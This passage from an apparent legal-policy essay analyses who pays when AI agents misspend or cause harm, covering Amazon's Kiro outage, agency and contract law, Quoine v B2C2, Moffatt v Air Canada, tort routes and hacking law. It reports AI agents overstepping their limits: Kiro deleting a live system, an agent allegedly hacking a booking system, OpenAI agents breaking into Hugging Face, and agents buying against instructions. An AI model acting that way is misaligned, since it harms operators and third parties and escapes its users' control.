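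Sharing blame among several people doesn't have to reduce how much each one deserves. If three people saw the same warning, and any of them could have stopped the spending, each may be fully to blame. But if each made a small and forgivable mistake, those mistakes can together cause a very large loss for which they deserve hardly any blame.

A company can still make one person accountable for the total spending by naming them before the agent starts. That person needs to be able to see all the spending and stop it, because otherwise naming them only determines who gets blamed.

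### Blame loaded onto the nearest worker

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the worker closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if she had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Elish named this misplaced blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

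Amazon's dispute over Kiro, its AI coding agent, is a useful test because Amazon developed the agent, employed the engineers who used it and owned the system that failed. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* describes a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Kiro change an AWS system. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to see their spending.

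Amazon told the paper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the disruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual work. The company called the event extremely limited. It affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denied that a second incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

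Both the permissions and Kiro's choice to delete the system caused the outage. Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, because the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that Amazon would normally have required, and a human with the same access could have done the same damage. But as Gizmodo observed, the deletion was not done by a human. Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", which would be more convincing if an engineer with the same access would have been just as likely to delete a live system to fix it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that AI tools make mistakes more common, and one outage can't show that they do.

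It is also unclear whether the "user" in "user error" was the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the role. If Amazon meant the engineer, there is some reason to suspect a crumple zone. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. They also said the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking this closely. The engineer is unlikely to have chosen either policy. Amazon also sells Kiro to outside customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product.

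But Amazon then introduced staff training and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests the problem wasn't just one careless engineer. The crumple-zone charge therefore fits Amazon's public wording better than the changes it made. The case doesn't fit a responsibility gap well either. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", and if that is right, whoever allowed agents to make such changes without a second approval could have foreseen the problem.

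Peer review may only move the crumple zone to the reviewer. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers a series of outages at Amazon's shopping business in early 2026. An executive reportedly planned to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having such a requirement, and said that only one incident was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. According to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), Amazon's top security engineer thinks that human review breaks down under repetition. A reviewer facing changes at the pace of the Bun port would end up approving work she had not read, and her name would be on the approval if the work failed.

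Kiro's own team now gives people fewer decisions to make. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms and leaves the on-call engineer to decide what to do. Almost 97% of its tool calls only read data. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent had a diagnosis ready in under 14 minutes. It is much more reasonable to ask a person for one decision, with the evidence attached, than for hundreds of approvals. But an engineer who has just woken up will depend heavily on the agent's summary, and if that summary is wrong, it would be unfair to blame her unless she had the time and access to check it.

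## When an agent's spending binds its operator

The DN42 operator asked volunteers to cover a bill from AWS. AWS had a much simpler claim, because whether someone owes money for a purchase usually depends on whether there was a contract, and a contract can bind a customer who has done nothing wrong. In most cases an agent's operator owes the bill, for several legal reasons that each have their own exceptions.

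### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. For example, a company's buyer who orders paper commits the company to pay for it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit cites the standard American definition, under which both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

An AI agent can't give that consent because it isn't a legal person, and courts are unlikely to start treating it as one. It also can't own money, appear in court or pay damages. A company can sue a human buyer who ignores a spending limit, but when an AI agent ignores one, the loss has to fall on one of the people or companies involved.

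### How a program makes a contract

American states dealt with part of this problem before modern AI agents existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them. The drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool, and whoever employs a tool as generally responsible for its results. The drafters were thinking of a bookshop's website that takes orders, but they also foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition to fit them.

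*Automated transactions; contracts*, the Massachusetts General Court's text of UETA section 14, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So an operator can't get out of a server rental merely because she was asleep when her agent ordered it. But UETA leaves it to other law to decide whether a particular order counts as hers.

Section 10 may let an operator cancel a mistaken purchase. Its wording concerns an error that an individual makes in dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 into a shop's order form that has no confirmation page. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it more broadly, as letting people cancel an agent's purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, which would cover many unattended purchases. It also notes that companies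 can't remove this right by contract. If the bookseller's own agent orders 100 copies, a court would have to decide whether the agent's error counts as hers.

Even then, she would have to notify the seller promptly and return what she received, and she must not have benefited from it. She could easily return a parcel of books, but she would have no way to return twenty hours of server time.

### Authority and ratification

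As Frankfurt Kurnit expects, courts will probably borrow from the law on human agents to decide whether an order counts as the operator's. Suppose again that the bookseller means to spend forty dollars and her AI agent rents twenty graphics servers.

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal communicates to the agent through instructions, settings or past practice. If she told the agent to stop at forty dollars, it had no actual authority to rent the servers. If she had let it rent similar machines five times without objecting, her permission for the sixth might be implied.

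*Apparent authority* depends on what she led the seller to believe. She gave the agent a key that the cloud company accepts, so the company can reasonably assume that orders placed with the key are hers. The company never saw the forty-dollar limit in her private prompt, so that limit may have no effect on what she owes. A limit on the account itself would have prevented the order. The company's belief must be reasonable, though, and it might not be if a small bookshop suddenly ordered 10,000 servers.

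A principal *ratifies* an agent's unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefit. If the bookseller discovers the servers and leaves them running until the catalogue is finished, she will struggle to argue later that the rental was unauthorised.

In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, proceed on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. Because the alleged agent was the company, the case gives little support for treating software as a legal agent.

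These doctrines may rarely come up with cloud and model providers, because the operator has already accepted the provider's terms. AWS's customer agreement has long made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. Such a clause covers activity by a runaway agent as well as by a thief with stolen keys. Companies that offer shopping agents also use their terms to disclaim responsibility for what the agents buy. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a clause that puts all responsibility on the user may be unenforceable if a court finds it unconscionable (grossly unfair).

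### Trades at 250 times the market price

If an agent agrees to an absurd price, the contract can sometimes fail because one side made a mistake and the other knew about it. But two programs can make a contract before anyone on either side knows about it. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the orders that kept trading going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but did not update this program to match. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Within six days the old orders had almost run out. Because so few orders were left, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and it automatically began buying ether on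 their behalf at the best price available.

The best price available soon came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's program normally based its offers on other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price so that it would keep working when there were too few orders. He first chose a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally to 10. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

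Four of the five judges sided with B2C2 on the contract. Because its program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, they looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote it and what he learned before the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he set out to exploit that. He had learned nothing about the fault, and had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm and keep the program running. The judges added that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of a trade.

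Quoine's own terms also weakened its case, because they described a filled order as "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website warned that Quoine might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts did not accept this as part of the contract. A provider that wants to undo absurd purchases has to secure that right in its contract beforehand.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. B2C2 had more or less answered that question the next morning, when it emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody else had relied on the trades, so he would have let them be undone.

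The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. Such an agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, and its developer never chose what to pay for a shirt. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose mental state should count in such cases. It could be the operator's, since the majority was willing to consider what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract. But if AI agents on both sides agree to a $3,000 price for a $30 shirt while everyone is asleep, there may be no one who knew of the mistake, and the sale would stand. Mance's test would give a more sensible result here.

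Neither test would have helped the DN42 operator. AWS charged for machines the agent had ordered, and there is no sign that AWS knew of any mistake. American courts also don't have to follow a decision from Singapore.

### An airline that disowned its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline went further than Quoine and disputed that its software was its own. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought outbound and return tickets, applied for the reduction, and was refused.

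Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them. It had to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. (The damages appear to be $20 too low, because the tribunal made two $10 mistakes when it added up the fares.)

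The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. The tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract or commit its owner to a purchase. Its reasoning also fits a company's own website better than an agent that shops on other people's websites. But its rejection of the excuse still applies to such agents, and the DN42 operator's plea was essentially the same excuse. A California statute, AB 316, has barred a similar one since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

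The most relevant recent ruling concerns an agent's access to a shop, not who pays for an unwanted order. In March 2026, a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court thought Amazon would probably show that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. A customer may therefore be able to authorise a purchase but not the way the agent makes it. By June the case was before a federal appeals court.

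A provider whose agent ignores a clear instruction may have broken its contract, so it seems too strong to say that nobody is currently obliged to repay what the agent loses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that view from researchers in discussing an agent that loses $10,000 on an unauthorised bet. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* is more careful. It summarises a paper by Bridget McCormack, the head of that arbitration body, and the law professor David Hoffman, who expect courts to apply doctrines that were not designed for autonomous agents, with expensive and unpredictable results.

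### A shirt the shopper did not want to buy

In an example from *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway.

The agent had no actual authority, because she had expressly refused to grant it. The shop could still argue apparent authority, since she had connected the agent to an account that could place orders. If she keeps the shirt and wears it, she has probably ratified the purchase. She should tell the shop at once and return the shirt unworn. Many shops would then refund her whether or not the agent had authority.

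If the shop refuses, her next step is to ask whether the payment was unauthorised. For a debit card, that depends on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rules for electronic payments from consumer accounts. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, these rules presume that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even if the transfer went beyond what she intended. It wouldn't help her to argue that the regulation refers to giving credentials to a "person" and that a program isn't one, because if the agent is only a tool, she made the transfer herself. She can protect herself against later charges by telling the bank that she has withdrawn the agent's access.

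If a thief took over her account instead, Regulation E would limit her loss to $50 if she reported it within two business days, or $500 within 60 days, as Bankrate explains. A bank can't raise these limits by contract, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Even with the $50 limit, she could have to pay the full price of a $30 shirt.

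The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z govern credit cards. A charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a cardholder can also dispute a charge if she did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed, so the shopper could refuse the parcel and dispute the charge. If she wins, the shop usually bears the loss. A credit card is therefore safer to give to an agent than a debit card, even though the order may count as authorised on both.

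Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, according to Experian's *What Is Regulation E and How Can It Help You?*, so the bookseller would have less protection if her agent paid from one. A bank can generally hold a customer to a commercial payment order or wire transfer, even an unauthorised one, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

Each of these disputes requires different proof:

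| Dispute over the shirt | Who has to prove what | Evidence likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper and her bank (debit card) | The bank has to show that she authorised the transfer | She gave the agent her credentials |
| Shopper and her card issuer (credit card) | The issuer has to show that the agent had authority, if she claims it had none | She connected the account, or paid for earlier orders |
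| Shop suing her for the price | The shop has to show that there was a contract that bound her | The order and the login |
| Shopper suing the agent's provider | She has to show that the agent broke her instruction | The original request and the agent's log |

The bank's burden of proof is lighter than it sounds, because proof that she handed over her credentials may be enough. Her own burden against the agent's provider could be heavier, since the provider probably holds the log. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada was in the best position to show what the bereavement fare would have been but did not, so the tribunal assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. A court might treat a provider's missing log the same way. She would still be wise to keep a screenshot of the instruction, as Moffatt did of the chatbot's answer.

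Goodwin considers the user's dispute with the provider the least settled. The shirt is an easy case because the instruction was explicit. In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a flight that meets every preference the traveller selected but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller never said that the connection had to be possible, but a human travel agent would have known that.

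### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives companies a common way to record what a shopper approved. In the version Google launched in 2025, these records are called mandates and are signed with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether a mandate was signed with that secret key and whether anyone has changed it since.

An *intent mandate* sets limits on what an agent may buy while the shopper is away, such as only a blue shirt for under $30. A *cart mandate* records the shopper's approval of the exact items and price when she is present. The card network and the issuer learn from a *payment mandate* that an agent took part. Luitel explains that, after a dispute, these records can show the limits the shopper approved and the information each company received.

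The shopper in the example would not have signed a mandate to buy anything, so a shop that required one would have refused the order. But the protocol can't prevent the purchase if the shop doesn't check for a mandate. Her agent may still have a standing permission to use her account, which she approved weeks earlier for another errand, and the shop's system may accept it even though she only asked the agent to search this time.

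A signature also doesn't prove that the limits match what the user asked for. If the software turns "find a shirt" into "buy a shirt" and she taps "approve" without reading, her signature is still good evidence against her. The signature can't show that she was the one holding the phone, either. The protocol doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies have to keep the evidence, so a record could be gone by the time somebody needs it.

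Card networks have added their own duties. Visa requires companies that offer agentic payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Goodwin notes that a company that complies will probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

### The Senate bill

Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. The bill had not settled these questions when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it, because it was still pending in the Commerce Committee.

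The bill would require large online platforms to admit registered agents that act for consumers. The agents, and in effect the companies that provide them, would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable real-time records. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could deregister companies that broke the rules, and violations could bring large civil penalties. A provider whose agent ignored "do not buy" would seem to have failed in its duty to follow instructions, but a penalty alone would not refund the shopper's $30.

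Davis Wright Tremaine finds nothing in the bill about when an agent's order binds its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide a loss. If an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" chooses a far more expensive room than the user expected, the user would rely on much the same law as now. The required records would help by making it easier to prove what happened, but a user who proves the booking was unwanted could still owe the money.

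### Refunds by right and refunds by goodwill

A customer has a legal right to a refund if a court would order one. She might have that right if a provider charged her for tokens that nobody used, or promised a hard cap on spending and then let spending exceed it. Regretting a correctly priced purchase does not give her that right.

AWS's decision to waive most of the DN42 bill looks like goodwill, since the operator had given the agent full access to the account and the billed machines had run. AWS wouldn't have to grant the same waiver to another customer who asked for one.

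Some protections that companies offer voluntarily become rights that customers can enforce. The OCC, a US bank regulator, lists zero-liability policies for unauthorised transactions among the protections that banks may choose to offer beyond what Regulation E requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider to offer protection against incorrect purchases by AI. If a company writes such a promise into its contract, a customer can enforce it on the terms given, although the company may be free to withdraw it for later purchases.

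In *Moffatt*, Air Canada had offered a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill and seems to have wanted the tribunal to deduct it from any damages. The tribunal deducted nothing because Moffatt had not accepted the coupon. Before an operator accepts a partial credit for a runaway bill, she should check whether doing so settles the rest of her claim.

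## Liability when an agent's conduct harms someone else

The shopper with the unwanted shirt could rely on her contracts with the shop, her bank and the agent's provider, but a stranger harmed by an agent has no such contract. For example, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

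When an agent harms someone, tort law can let that person claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible, even if the two sides never had any dealings. But tort law compensates injury and property damage much more readily than purely financial loss, which is what agents that misspend resources tend to cause.

Suppose the bookseller's contractor tells an agent to look up her 4,000 books in the free catalogue of a small company that sells prints of old book covers. He doesn't set a spending limit. The agent gets stuck and requests the same pages all weekend, which takes the company's website down. The company's web host charges it $3,000 for the traffic, and it loses $6,000 in profit on missed orders. The company has four main ways to claim the $9,000.

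| Route | What the print company must prove | Whom it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates | The operator, and the developer if its own carelessness contributed |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a tort in the course of the job | The employer, here the contractor's firm |
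| Strict liability | The defendant carried on an activity that a strict rule covers, and the activity caused the loss | Whoever carries on the activity, usually the operator |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused a kind of damage that the rules cover | The developer as manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or seller |

### Negligence and the skipped spending limit

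The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, about 21 hours after the man in charge of it went ashore. Hand thought its owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. A precaution is due, he reasoned, when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

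B < P × L

Suppose a hard cap would have cost the contractor $120, including an hour of his time and the nuisance of restarting runs it stopped by mistake. A 2% chance of losing $9,000 in a runaway weekend is an expected loss of $180. The cap would have cost less than that, so he was negligent to skip it.

Strictly, the comparison should use only the loss that the cap would have prevented. If the cap had stopped the agent after the first $1,000 of damage, it would have prevented $8,000 of loss, which is an expected loss of $160 at a 2% probability. The cap is still required, but only narrowly, and it would not be at any probability below 1.5%.

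Paying someone $25 an hour to watch the agent for all 48 hours would have cost $1,200, far more than the $180 at stake. On these numbers, it was reasonable to leave the agent unsupervised, but careless not to set a limit on it.

Courts seldom do this calculation with real figures, and for agents nobody has a reliable value for P. It can't be calculated from Cyera's count of incidents, for example, because that count leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. A precise value matters less when a precaution is very cheap. If the cap were a single setting that cost $5, a chance of harm above one in 1,600 would be enough to require it.

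Foreseeability is a harder problem. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that claims in negligence, strict liability and product liability all depend on it, while AI companies often say they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Treating the agent as a human helper or a machine doesn't remove the difficulty. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that responsibility for either depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the defendant took. They add that the necessary knowledge is split between developers, who know how their models tend to fail, and users, who know how they will use them.

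This objection looks weak for the contractor. He only needed to foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular website, and agents that repeat a failed step are a familiar problem. The Australian user has a better argument, because someone who asks for a place in a class would hardly expect a break-in, at least the first time.

The print company might also struggle to prove what went wrong inside the agent. Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to know. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A weekend of identical requests seems similar, since a carefully managed catalogue job wouldn't normally produce them. Another difficulty, according to law professor Ryan Calo, is that the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable AI safety practice. A court therefore has little to compare a defendant's testing and safeguards with.

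Developers can also be liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability as a way to govern the companies that build and release the most general AI models. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that aims to clarify how English law applies to new technology, is more cautious. Its final statement on AI harms, published on 7 July 2026 according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), doesn't bind courts. It concludes that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports. The print company would therefore do better to sue the contractor.

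The final statement also discusses harm with several causes, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. Suppose the website fails at 350 requests a second, and five careless operators' agents each send 100. No agent could have brought the site down alone, but any four would have been enough, so each operator could say that its agent made no difference. Instead of requiring proof that the damage wouldn't have happened without the defendant, English law sometimes accepts proof that the defendant "materially contributed" to it. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't apply this to AI.

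A court might reduce the print company's damages if the company noticed the flood on Friday night and could easily have blocked it. Pinsent Masons quotes the statement's example of a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge, and its point that a defence based on the claimant's own conduct can reduce liability but never extinguish it.

### Why an agent is not an employee

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his rounds, his employer has to pay, even if it chose and trained him well. One could argue that the same rule should apply to an agent, since it may do a job that an employee used to do. Under that rule, the print company would not have to show that any human was careless.

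Vicarious liability passes on someone else's liability, and an AI agent has none to pass on because it isn't a legal person. The taskforce took this view in its draft and kept it in the final statement. By its reasoning, an employer can still be vicariously liable for a person who uses AI negligently. If an employee of the contractor's firm skipped the cap, the firm would be liable. The bookseller probably wouldn't be, because people who hire an independent contractor are not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness.

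This leaves a gap when every human was careful and the agent still did damage. English law partly fills it with *non-delegable duties*, which a person must meet whoever or whatever does the work. Mishcon de Reya cites an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A hospital whose AI harms a patient is likely to be liable even if using the AI was reasonable. But a web contractor owes no such duty to the owner of a website his agent happens to visit.

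The objection is rather formal, since a legislature could order courts to treat the agent as an employee. Courts would then need to decide whether software had behaved carelessly. They could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless, as someone who loaded the same page all weekend would be. Reed and colleagues doubt that the comparison can go very far, because an agent doesn't reach decisions as a person does and is less predictable than an employee. But those differences could equally be a reason to make the employer's liability stricter.

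### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if nobody was careless. The traditional examples are blasting and keeping wild animals. The print company wouldn't have to estimate the chance of the agent running out of control over a weekend or the cost of a cap, but it would still have to prove that the contractor's agent caused the outage.

American courts reserve strict liability mainly for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. Cataloguing books with an agent is not very dangerous, and it is no longer unusual. Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

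New legislation could change that. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would not cover the print company's case. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley described a broader principle, "if you break it, you pay for it."

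The main argument against Hawley's rule is that careful operators would pay as much as careless ones. A contractor who set a cap, tried the agent on ten books and still caused $1,000 of damage would owe $1,000. That is harsh if paying implies blame, but paying doesn't have to imply blame. He chose to run the agent and hoped to profit from it, while the print company had no say. Unlike the Hand formula as courts normally apply it, strict liability would also give him a reason to consider whether he needs an agent at all.

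### Defective products and the new European rules

Product liability is the most direct way to hold the developer liable, but it was not designed for software. The Law Gazette notes that strict liability under the UK's Consumer Protection Act doesn't apply to pure software. American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, the court can also presume a defect or causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult.

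The directive leaves out most of the losses in this section. Only individuals can claim under it, so the print company can't. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, damage to property used only for work, or damage to data used for work. It also excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If a commercial agent wiped the family photographs from someone's home computer, the owner could claim against the agent's manufacturer, but she couldn't claim for $3,000 that it ran up on her cloud account.

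Even where the rules apply, a defect may be hard to identify. Any agent can make a mistake, and the developer will point out that its software offered a spending limit that the contractor didn't use. The print company could reply that a safer design would have switched the limit on by default. In many American states the court would then weigh the cost of that design against the harm it would prevent, which repeats much of the argument about negligence.

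### The excuse that California has abolished

AB 316, a California statute, stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It removes one defense against claims under the four routes to liability but does not add a fifth route. The state Assembly accepted the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow in that the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers can't foresee, and that courts may struggle as a result. Defendants can still make a similar argument, so although the contractor can't say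 that the agent chose to repeat the requests by itself, he can say that nobody in his position would have expected it to.

AB 316 may matter more when a jury divides up the loss. If a jury could assign 30% of the fault to the agent, the print company might never recover $2,700 of its $9,000, because an agent can't pay. The statute seems to rule this out, since it preserves only arguments about the fault of another "person or entity". The contractor could still blame the developer, which has money to pay.

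### Losses that are only financial

Even if the print company proves that the contractor was careless, it may recover nothing, because nobody was hurt and none of its property was damaged.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), careless workmen cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal, but none of the £1,767 it would have made from four more batches before the power came back. The same carelessness caused all three losses, but the first two were recoverable because they resulted from damage to the metal. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2019, when it rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers after a gas leak drove residents away.

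Courts worry that purely financial losses have no natural limit. When the print company's website fails, a framing shop that relies on the company's customers may lose business too, and so may the courier who delivers for both. If the contractor had to compensate them all, a mistake that wasted a few hundred dollars in tokens could bankrupt him. People can also protect themselves against many such losses through contracts or insurance.

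That reasoning is a better argument for denying the courier's claim than the print company's. The agent sent its requests directly to the company's website, so there is no long chain of victims. If the flood of requests had also corrupted the company's files, a court might have found physical damage, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property. It seems arbitrary that $9,000 could depend on whether files were corrupted.

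In negligence, a duty of care is much harder to establish for a financial loss than for a physical one. English courts usually look for a special relationship, such as the one between an adviser and someone who relies on the advice, and two strangers on the internet don't have one. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, the taskforce's draft stated that the negligence analysis is essentially the same for both kinds of loss, which is true of the list of things a claimant must prove.

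### Tools, intent and hacking law

Hacking laws can give victims of financial loss a stronger claim. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows a civil claim for losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Losses include the cost of responding to an intrusion and revenue lost because service was interrupted. The print company would have a weak claim because its catalogue was open to anyone. A claim would be stronger if the contractor's agent had used another client's login for a paid database or broken into a booking system, but the claimant would need to show that someone intended the unauthorised access.

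Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks AI agents make responsibility seem less clear than it is. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he compared them to tools. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would wonder what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson sees describing agents in human terms as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson also thinks it is too early for new laws.

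Five days later Ohm testified to the Senate subcommittee, which was examining cases such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He agreed that agents don't act independently of the companies behind them. He said the reports on the break-in would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee." But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and no human at OpenAI appears to have intended that.

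The two views are compatible, because Ferguson was mainly discussing consumer protection law, which generally doesn't require proof of intent. But his view makes Ohm's problem worse, because if the agent is only a tool, it has no intentions of its own, and a court can look only for a human who intended the break-in. Comparing an agent to a tool also works best when someone told the agent to do what it did. The Australian user told his agent to get a place in a class, and nothing suggests he told it to hack anything.

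Lawyers disagree about whether earlier incidents affect a company's criminal liability when its AI agent hacks someone else's system. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, who would not consider charges under the present statute. The department's policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim ignorance, because after three or four incidents the others know what agents can do.

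Kajunju's argument seems stronger as a case for negligence than for intent. A company that knows agents sometimes break into systems can foresee another break-in and should take more care, but that knowledge doesn't show that anyone intended this particular one. The argument also applies better to an AI company that has read all the incident reports than to a web contractor who has read none.

On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable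 for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). This would matter a great deal to small operators if they could face criminal charges for something their agent did unprompted.

### The FTC inquiry

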